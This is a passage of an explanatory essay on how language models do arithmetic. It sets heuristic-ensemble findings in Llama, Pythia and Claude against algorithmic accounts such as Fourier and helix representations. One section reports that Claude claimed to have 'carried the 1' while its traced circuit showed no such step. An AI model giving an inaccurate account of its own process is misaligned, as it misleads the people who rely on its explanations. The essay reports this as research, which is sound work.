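# Whether an ensemble of learned heuristics counts as executing a reasoning algorithm

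## What is the difference between a heuristic, a lookup table and an algorithm?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Such models can do sums and solve logic puzzles. Researchers who study how they do this often find many small rules, each only partly reliable, whose effects add up to an answer, rather than a single clean procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "bag of heuristics". People disagree about whether a system that works this way carries out an algorithm, and about whether it reasons. Part of the disagreement is over what the words mean, so it helps to begin with a sum small enough to do in the head, such as 36 + 59.

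### Three ways to add 36 and 59

Column addition, the method taught in school, solves 36 + 59 one column at a time. The units give 6 + 9 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. The tens and the carry give 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95. The method needs the hundred one-digit sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, a rule for the carry, and an instruction to move one column left and repeat until the columns run out. None of this is specific to 36 or 59, so the same rules will add two numbers of two hundred digits each.

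An algorithm is a finite, general procedure that gives the right output for every input it is meant to handle. Column addition is an example. Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* lists five features of algorithms. An algorithm stops after finitely many steps, and each step is precisely defined. It takes its inputs from a specified set, and its outputs have a specified relation to them. Its operations are basic enough that a person could do them exactly with pencil and paper. Knuth observes that a recipe isn't precise enough to be an algorithm, because "add a dash of salt" doesn't specify where the salt should go.

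Another way to get 95 is to look up 36 + 59 in a list of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with the total beside each pair. This list is a lookup table, which stores an output for each input. It is never wrong within its range, but it has no row for 100 + 1, and the row for 36 + 59 doesn't help with 36 + 60. Extending the table to three-digit numbers takes a million rows, and every further digit multiplies the length by a hundred.

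Finding a row in a table satisfies all five of Knuth's conditions for an algorithm. The requirement that an algorithm be general excludes it, because a lookup table is as long as the list of cases it covers. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since column addition also uses a hundred-row table of single-digit sums. But column addition reuses that table in every column, so a short description covers unlimited cases.

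The last method uses two cues. The total is near 92, based on a rough sense of the size of the two numbers, and it ends in 5 because 6 + 9 does. Both cues come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which reports finding them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the first cue alone leaves ten candidates. The second alone leaves twenty, from 5 to 195. Only 95 fits both, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

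Each cue is a heuristic: a simple rule that uses part of the input and is incomplete or sometimes wrong when used alone. For example, "ends in 5" ignores the tens digits. Psychologists use the word in much the same way. *Heuristic Decision Making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that "ignore part of the information". It finds that ignoring information can give more accurate judgments than weighing all of it when samples are small and outcomes are hard to predict. Addition offers no such advantage, because nothing about 36 + 59 is uncertain. A heuristic for sums has to be useful in some other way, for instance by combining well with other heuristics.

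A heuristic ensemble combines many heuristics by adding their contributions together to choose one answer. Suppose one heuristic gives a point to every number from 88 to 97, and another gives a point to every number that ends in 5. Then 92 and 85 have one point each and 95 has two, so 95 is chosen. The points can be added in any order, whereas in column addition the carry must be worked out before the tens digit.

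### Why a right answer leaves the method open

All of these methods output 95. The standard way to describe what they share and how they differ comes from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels for understanding an information-processing device, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The register computes addition, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should affect the total, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would compute the wrong function.

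At the algorithmic level, we ask how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to get from input to output. The register might use ordinary numerals and carrying. The choice of representation matters because it can make a procedure easier or harder. Multiplication, for example, is harder with Roman numerals. At the implementation level, we ask what the device is made of. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, which runs it on wires and transistors.

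Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely connected. Several algorithms can compute the same function, and the same algorithm can run in very different physical systems. So we can infer very little about the procedure from the answer 95. Even a perfect score on all 10,000 pairs wouldn't identify the procedure, because column addition and the table both achieve one, and so do the two cues if the estimate is never too far off.

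You can learn more about a method from its mistakes than from its correct answers, because different algorithms, as Marr wrote, "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio dropped their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of evidence from human perception, but they kept their theory of what the brain was computing. A child who adds 36 + 59 and forgets the carry gets 85. Someone who combines a rough estimate with the correct last digit also gets 85 if the estimate is 89, because 85 is the closest number ending in 5. That error alone doesn't show which method was used. On 32 + 41, which has no carry, the child correctly gets 73, while an estimate that is again six too low leads to 63. A misprint in a lookup table would make the answer wrong for one pair of numbers without affecting neighboring pairs.

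Different procedures can compute the same function, so an accurate description of what a system computes may not tell us how it does so. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic description of what a network computes can be useful even if the network's internal procedure isn't symbolic. For example, a system can be correctly described as adding even if it never carries a digit.

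### What happens in one run of a language model

Finding out which procedure a model uses requires knowing roughly what is in it. Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool that lets non-experts experiment on models, describes this list as the model's running state for that token.

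Each layer has attention heads and a feedforward block. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In "36 + 59 =", they can bring information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign, where the model has to produce an answer. The feedforward block works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron is a unit that becomes active on some inputs and then makes certain outputs more or less likely.

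A forward pass is one run of the model from its input to the next token. Every pass uses the same number of layers, whether the sum is easy or hard. To produce a longer text, the model appends the new token to the input and runs again. Llama3-8B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce 95 in one forward pass and can't write down the 5 before working out the tens digit.

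The arithmetic of a feedforward block is simple enough to write out. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it as

output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

where n₁ is how active neuron 1 is on this input, and w₁ is a fixed list of numbers, learned in training, that belongs to that neuron. A neuron that is silent contributes nothing. The block adds the total to the running state, and attention heads add their outputs in the same way. After the last layer, the model converts the running state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a final step turns them into probabilities.

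Because the components all add to one running state, the logit for "95" is itself a sum:

logit of 95 = contribution of the starting state + contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feedforward blocks

By holding fixed the rescaling step near the end of the model for a given prompt, researchers can split the score for a single answer into contributions from each component. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for a model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. It notes that the method is limited because it attributes each part of the score to the component that wrote it last, even if the information came from somewhere earlier.

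The logits of every transformer are sums of contributions from its components, so finding such a sum does not show that a model is a heuristic ensemble. One could build a transformer that performs column addition, with early layers working out the carry and later layers using it, and its final scores would still be a sum over components. To call a model a heuristic ensemble, one has to know what the separate contributions respond to and whether they depend on one another.

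### How researchers test the parts

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that accounts for its behavior on a given task. Lindsey and colleagues traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They described the circuit in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often match a recognizable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" raised the score of "Austin". The team traced the circuit using a more readable stand-in for the model, so it was a hypothesis until they tested it on the model itself.

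One such test is ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what stops working. Researchers may set a neuron's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Dallas features below zero. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Damage almost anywhere might lower performance a little, so a good ablation experiment needs a comparison. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* compares switching off chosen groups of components with switching off random groups of the same size.

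In activation patching, researchers replace a part's activity on one input with its activity on another to see what that part causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing". The example in *PatchLens* takes three forward passes. In the first, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal states. In the second, it continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it runs on the Colosseum prompt again with one saved state from the Eiffel Tower run pasted in at a chosen layer and position. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer in that setting. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

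*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places circuits and activation patching at Marr's implementation level, alongside the study of single neurons. That seems right about the tools, though their results can also be evidence about the algorithmic level above. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". We would expect this if the model first finds the state and then looks up its capital, but not if it relies on a memorized link from "Dallas" straight to "Austin".

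### Three questions that run together

Discussions of model arithmetic often conflate three questions: whether the system computes the function, meaning it gives the right output for each input; whether it does so by an algorithm; and whether what it does is reasoning.

The 10,000-row table computes addition for numbers from 0 to 99, but it isn't a general procedure, and hardly anyone would say that it reasons. A cash register adds by an algorithm, and few people would say that it reasons either, so having an algorithm doesn't obviously make something a reasoner. Now suppose a shopper sees prices of 36 and 59, notices that one is under 40 and the other under 60, and concludes that 100 will cover both. Most people would say she reasoned, even though she never worked out the total.

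Published work doesn't always distinguish between executing an algorithm, understanding and reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues ask whether models learn robust algorithms or memorize their training data. They introduce the question with the phrase "true algorithmic comprehension", which implies understanding as well as procedure, but their experiments concern the procedure. Researchers who describe models' mechanisms similarly also reach opposite conclusions about whether models reason. Lincroft and colleagues write that users take a model's outputs for retrieval, reasoning or thinking "when the process is none of these". Lindsey and colleagues describe a model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin as "genuine two-step reasoning" that runs alongside shortcuts.

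## What evidence shows that language models do arithmetic with many small rules?

Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) make the fullest case that language models do arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B and repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the four models had extra training in arithmetic.

Every prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. The running example is "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. Both numbers ranged from 0 to 300. The answer had to be a single token, which excluded negative results and very large ones. Division was whole-number division, so the answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. On these prompts, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications.

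### Narrowing the model down to a few thousand neurons

The researchers began with activation patching. They ran the model on 226 − 68 while overwriting one component with its activity from an unrelated prompt, such as 21 + 17. If the component matters, the overwrite should make 158 less likely and 38 more likely. Their score averages the two changes:

effect = ½ × [ (rise in P(38)) ÷ (old P(38)) + (fall in P(158)) ÷ (new P(158)) ]

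P(38) is the probability that the model gives to 38. If a patch raises P(38) from 1% to 5% and lowers P(158) from 90% to 30%, the first term is 4 and the second is 2, so the component scores 3. A component with no influence scores 0.

Most feedforward blocks mattered, but very few attention heads did. For all four operators, the same three heads copy information to the equals sign. One copies the first number, one copies the operator and one copies the second number. The researchers then stopped earlier heads from moving anything into the positions that these three read from, and the circuit worked as well as before. So the equals sign receives information about 226 and 68 separately, and the model first combines them there.

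To find where the answer appears, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict it from the model's running state at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the equals sign, from layer 16 of 32 onward.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested the circuit by replacing everything outside it with its average activity over many arithmetic prompts. Their measure, faithfulness, is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every component replaced by its average, and 1 if it matches the full model. Llama3-8B's circuit averaged 0.96. The lowest score was 0.90 for multiplication, which also needed 20 attention heads, while the other operators needed six. They describe 0.96 as 96% of the model's performance, which slightly overstates the result. Faithfulness compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so a circuit that always ranked the right answer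 a close second would still score near 1.

This circuit was large because it contained every feedforward block, so the researchers patched neurons one at a time in the later layers. Few had much effect. The researchers could keep only the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the neurons there, and replace the other activations with their averages without losing much faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons per operator.

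Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, but this overstates how far the operators use different neurons. The figure seems to come from comparing the operators in pairs. On average, the neurons important to both operators in a pair make up 54% of those important to either. Two operators with 3,200 important neurons each and that overlap would share about 2,240 of them, or about 70%. At most about 30% of an operator's important neurons can therefore be unimportant to all three of the others.

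The answer also depends on how researchers pick the neurons. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons in Llama3-8B by how well their activity distinguishes the calculations at one digit position. Ranked this way, the top 100 neurons for addition and for subtraction overlap by only 9% to 20%, depending on the digit.

### How the model gets to 158

The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to find which prompts activate it. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the running state, which favors some answers over others. To find which answers, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the list directly into scores for tokens.

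Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another neuron responds when the result ends in 8. For 226 − 68, these two neurons support the correct answer, 158, but they support 168 and 178 just as much. A rule for results with a 5 in the tens place, or for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would distinguish 158 from the other two.

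A third neuron in this example becomes active when the second number is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. This neuron can't favor 158 by itself, because 68 alone gives no information about the result. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics and suggest that they encode information for later layers to use. So the ensemble has some internal order, although they call the mechanism an "unordered combination" of heuristic types. That phrase describes the final adding of scores better than the whole computation of 158 from 226 and 68.

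From plots like these, the researchers defined five types of heuristic by eye:

| Type | What activates the neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
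| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, favors 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | Result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An automatic procedure then labeled the neurons by rule. For example, 4,216 subtractions in the range tested fit the rule "the result is from 150 to 180". For each neuron, the procedure found the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron most raised the score of the right answer. If at least 60% of them also fit the rule, the neuron got that label. Neurons could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 got at least one.

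There were no known correct labels to compare against, so the researchers chose the 60% threshold by manually estimating how many labels would be wrong and how many neurons would be missed. The threshold is also much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones, which makes labels for narrow rules much better evidence. The rule covering those 4,216 subtractions includes about 9% of all the allowed ones, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on the numbers would overlap with it by about 9%. The same neuron would overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even", which covers half of the allowed subtractions, and that is close to the 60% needed for a label.

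### What happens when researchers remove the rules

The labels come from matching neurons' activity to rules, which doesn't show that the model needs those neurons. Nikankin and colleagues used two ablation experiments to test whether it does.

In the first experiment, they removed one kind of rule at a time. For each rule, they took 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't, then set every neuron labeled with that rule to zero. Accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit the rule, as expected if the labels are right. But accuracy on those prompts fell by only 29 points on average, from 95%, so the model still got about two thirds of them right.

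Removing neurons has so little effect for two reasons. First, some neurons aren't active on every prompt that fits their rule, so removing them makes no difference to the prompts they miss. Second, several rules support each answer. Suppose four rules each give a point to 158: the result is in the 150s, it ends in 8, it is even, and it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If "ends in 8" is removed, 158 still wins with three points, because the last two rules together imply that the number ends in 8, and 158 is the only number in the 150s that does.

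The second experiment deals with this redundancy by testing each prompt separately. For each correctly answered prompt, the researchers worked out which rules fit it and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit the prompt. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when the matching neurons were removed. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

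This is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for particular sums, but weaker evidence about how those neurons work together. For rules about the result, the sorting procedure already selects neurons that raise the score of the right answer, so removing them should hurt performance whether they act as independent rules or as parts of one coordinated procedure.

A harder test is to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried this for addition. They first found 320 important neurons in Llama3-8B. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%. To change an answer such as 120 + 16 = 136 to 137, they then silenced the 50 neurons most important for answers ending in 6 and set the 50 most important for answers ending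 in 7 to their average activity on such answers. This produced the intended last digit 81.4% of the time across all pairs of digits. The success rate for the tens digit was 68.1%. Some changes worked much better than others. Turning a final 0 into a 2 succeeded 95.2% of the time, but turning it into a 4 succeeded only 29.9% of the time.

### Why some answers come out wrong

An ensemble could fail on a prompt because too few rules cover it, or because the rules that cover it support the right answer too weakly. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong.

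Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But together, the heuristic neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on those prompts. A neuron might match a prompt but be barely active on it, or its list might give the right number only a small boost.

The difference was slight and the sample small. It also leaves out the scores of wrong answers, which matter because the model outputs whichever number has the highest score. Even with strong support for the correct answer, 158, the model will get the sum wrong if 168 has more. The gap between the scores of the correct answer and its closest rival would be a better guide to why the model fails.

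### Did the rules replace something else during training?

A model might start with one method and switch to another later in training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a switch in Pythia-6.9B, because copies saved throughout its training are public. They examined copies saved 10,000 steps apart, from the earliest that did arithmetic well (step 23,000) to the final one (step 143,000).

The final set of rules built up gradually during training. At each stage, neurons that still had the same label at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. The rest came from rules that later faded. Removing the neurons that matched a prompt sharply reduced accuracy at every stage, as it did in the finished model. Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that a separate algorithmic mechanism is "unlikely".

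That seems a fair reading for Pythia, but Pythia is bad at arithmetic. Its final accuracy averages 43% and is 4% for subtraction. Its best result is 75% for division, where half of the allowed prompts have the answer 0. So its training history shows how a model learned to do arithmetic poorly. A model that reaches 95% could have learned differently, and the Llama3 experiments don't test this because they cover only the finished models.

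### Neither robust algorithms nor memorization?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Belinkov, a coauthor of the paper, also places the method somewhere between memorizing and generalizing in a 2025 talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*.

The case against memorization is the stronger half of the argument, if memorization means using a lookup table. The range tested contains 90,601 additions and the model has only 3,200 important neurons, so it can't have a neuron for each sum. Many of these neurons also respond to wide bands of prompts, while a row in a lookup table would respond to only one. Nikankin and colleagues still call the individual rules "memorized", which is reasonable because the model may have stored the fact that certain pairs of numbers lead to results between 150 and 180.

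The evidence against an algorithm is weaker. Llama3-8B's mistakes don't rule one out, since a child who knows column addition can still forget to carry. Finding that each neuron follows a partial rule also doesn't show what the rules do together. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that some of these neurons are parts of circuits that each work out one digit. A neuron for remainders after division by 5 could belong to a units-digit circuit, and one for results from 200 to 290 could belong to a circuit for higher digits. Their evidence for this is exploratory, but the same neurons could be either separate heuristics or parts of a digit-by-digit algorithm.

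Nikankin and colleagues also chose the categories themselves, which they list as a limitation. Du and colleagues applied the same 60% test with a narrower set of rules, one for each digit in each place of the result, and could label only 66 of their 320 neurons. The model couldn't add without those 320 neurons, and a simple classifier that read them all together could identify each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. The information was therefore mostly spread across neurons that didn't individually pass the test. So the 91% figure partly reflects how many rules the researchers tested for, and it is a simplification to say that each neuron implements one rule.

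One could instead choose the candidate rules before looking inside the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) takes its rules for comparing quantities from the structure of the task, then tests which best predict what models do. This makes it harder to fit the categories to the neurons, but it could miss a rule that nobody thought of.

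In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different method to trace circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly newer model trained to follow instructions. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found neurons that track the answer's last digit, its tens digit and whether it is odd or even. This independent support for the individual neurons suggests that the rules aren't an artifact of one team's methods.

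Another limitation is how the models read numbers. All four have a single token for 226, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models which read single digits might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues argue that such models face a different task altogether. When asked for 347 + 231, Gemma 2 9B only has to produce the 5 of 578 in its first forward pass. They found that, just before this first digit, many neurons are sensitive to the hundreds calculation, fewer to the tens and none to the units. This is roughly what one would expect if the model works out the digit it needs next and checks for a carry. Even then, it wouldn't be using the schoolbook method, which starts from the right.

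The four models are also old and fairly small. GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. GPT-J averages only 37% on the test prompts, so most of the evidence comes from the two Llama models. Belinkov acknowledges that, more generally, current methods for studying the insides of models focus on simple tasks and small models. These experiments don't show how today's strongest models add.

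Nikankin and colleagues' own results count against their suggestion that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. They describe both Pythia and Llama3-8B as using heuristic ensembles, yet Pythia averages 43% accuracy and Llama3-8B averages 95%. They also propose that Llama3-70B has a more sophisticated ensemble because it is larger and had more modern training. If so, scaling and better training can improve an ensemble a great deal, whether or not they can make one perfect.

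### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

All the evidence so far comes from bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". In a July 2026 study, researchers examined whether the same neurons are active when a problem is written as a story or as Python code. If the ensemble consisted of heuristics tied to the bare format, rewording the problem should activate different neurons.

The study covered three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each format, the researchers shortlisted neurons with attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, and then tested the shortlisted ones with activation patching itself. They kept the neurons that were important in all three formats. In Llama3-8B, this left 733 to 803 neurons for each operator.

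To test this shared set, they first replaced the activation of every other neuron in the later feedforward blocks with its average. Keeping between 100 and 500 shared neurons per layer brought the model close to its normal performance on addition and subtraction. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually as more neurons were kept. They then removed only the shared neurons, and performance collapsed, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

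A model often solves a problem in one format and fails it in another. Llama3-8B gets 97% of multiplications right in Python, but 75% in symbols and 65% in words. The researchers took problems that the model had solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the successful run was a word problem, but the results varied more when it was code. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

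The 97% comes from copying activity out of a run that has already solved the same problem, so its late neurons are already pushing toward 158. This is closer to supplying the answer than to repairing the calculation. Still, the copied activity works even though it comes from a different format, so the formats seem to share a final stage. If so, the failures must begin earlier, where the model reads the problem and passes the numbers along. The researchers didn't trace that part.

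The shared neurons only partly follow the same rules in each format. For addition, 54% of the labeled neurons in Llama3-8B had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with between 20% and 25% for the other operators. These rates are far above what shuffled labels would give, and many of the remaining neurons had some rule types in common across formats. But a neuron can be important in all three formats without fitting the same description in each.

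Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics behind an answer "unrelated", which could mean two things. One is that each heuristic applies only to a particular way of posing the problem. The July study is strong evidence against this, at least for small Llama models. A neuron that helps with 226 − 68 probably also helps when someone has 226 apples and eats 68 of them. The other possible meaning is that the rules work independently of one another, so that the range rule has the same effect whatever the last-digit rule does. The July experiments don't test this because they copied, kept or removed the shared neurons as a group.

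## Do other studies of model addition find a single procedure?

Tracing how a model's rules feed into one another is one way to learn whether they work independently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59 in *Circuit Tracing*, and they too concluded that the model combines heuristics. Other researchers studied how models represent numbers or handle carries, and some of them describe a single procedure.

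### Claude's paths through 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced which features activate which others in the readable stand-in for Claude, where features replace the neurons in the feedforward blocks. At the equals sign in "36 + 59 =", they found several paths running in parallel. On one path, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for the final 6 and the final 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A further path estimates the sum with moderate precision. In the last layers, the paths together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

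Nothing in this circuit carries a 1. The rough estimate covers the whole sum, units included, so the circuit doesn't need a carry.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table" features. The one for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorize. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this middle step because a feature can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature took the two numbers as its inputs and was active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 supply the same four inputs, so their two totals add up to the same amount as before. At least one of them must therefore also activate the feature, though neither pair sums to 5.

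The researchers then changed the features' activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit path became inactive, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. If the model had replaced the missing 6 with a second 9, then 9 + 9 = 18 would explain the 8, but suppressing the 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91. The experiment does show that, on this sum, researchers can disrupt the last digit without disrupting the tens digit.

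Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Their results make this contrast less sharp, because the circuit has a fixed order, from the numbers to the table-like features to properties of the sum to the answer, and most of the later steps depend on earlier ones.

### One feature in citations and tables

The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier periods in the table had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. They also found it active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

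To test whether the feature affected the year predicted in the citation, the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 to a 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. So the model reuses a small piece of addition wherever a sum is useful, rather than only recalling the answer to "36 + 59". The researchers couldn't explain how it recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

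The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When the model completes a line of code with the value of (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it to answer 9. The multiplication sign activates other features, which use the 9 to reach 27.

The citation experiment is evidence of usefulness in many contexts, but not of correctness for every pair of numbers, which an algorithm requires.

### What Claude said it did

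Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and then to explain briefly how it got 95. Claude answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers traced the circuit that produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method.

The researchers think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, and separately learned to add through training that adjusted its internal connections until its answers were right. Nothing in that training required the connections to match the explanations. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method. Claude's description would have led researchers to conclude that it used column addition.

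It is less certain how often Claude adds in this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can show that information about 59 reached the equals sign but not why. Claude could also be using a second process that the method does not detect, perhaps even one that handles carries.

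### Numbers as waves

Other research starts with how models store numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2-XL after extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, which raised its accuracy to 99.7%. A Fourier feature is a part of the model's internal activity that rises and falls in a regular wave as the number increases. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. A wave with a period of 10 has the same height at 8, 18 and 108, so it carries information about the last digit.

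For 15 + 93 = 108, the researchers split the model's scores for possible answers into waves. The slow waves raised the scores of numbers near 108, and the fast ones raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 2, 5 or 10. Adding just the five largest waves gave 108 the highest score.

They then filtered out waves. Removing slow waves from the feedforward blocks cut accuracy to 36%. The wrong answers still had the right last digit but were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from the attention heads cut accuracy to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. These are the errors one would expect if slow waves determine the size of the answer and fast waves determine its last digit.

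The waves come from general training on text. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on addition alone, it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it number representations from a model trained on text, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that larger models work this way too, partly because all of GPT-4's errors on their test were multiples of 10. That is weak evidence, since a child who forgets to carry into the tens column is also off by exactly 10.

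### Addition as turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar waves in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had extra training in addition. They propose that these models represent a number *a* as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The nine entries in brackets are the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods. C is a table of weights that the researchers fitted to the model's activity. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. With only one such pair, counting upward traces a helix, the shape of a spring, because the position moves around the circle while the first entry keeps growing.

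On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, a method that researchers call the Clock algorithm and first described in small networks trained on remainders. Here is 36 + 59:

| Numbers on the dial | Turn per unit | 36 | 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
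| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

A perfectly precise model could read 95 off the largest dial and use the plain number in the list to rule out 195. But the numbers on that dial are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The small dials make up for this imprecision. On the dial of 10, for example, the last digit can still be read correctly with an error of up to 18°.

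To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on sums with the wrong first number, patched in the state for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. At the most effective layer, it rose by 8.34 with the real state, 7.21 with a state rebuilt from the helix formula, and 6.13 with the best general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the formula's success. The helix does less well on tasks other than addition. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the rebuilt state raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real state, and the general-purpose summary did better than the helix.

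The formula also predicts much of what single neurons do. The researchers kept 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and replaced each one's input with a fitted combination of waves in the first number, the second number and the sum. The model performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the real inputs to those neurons.

What Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find is the turning itself. They suggest that the model uses the identity

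cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

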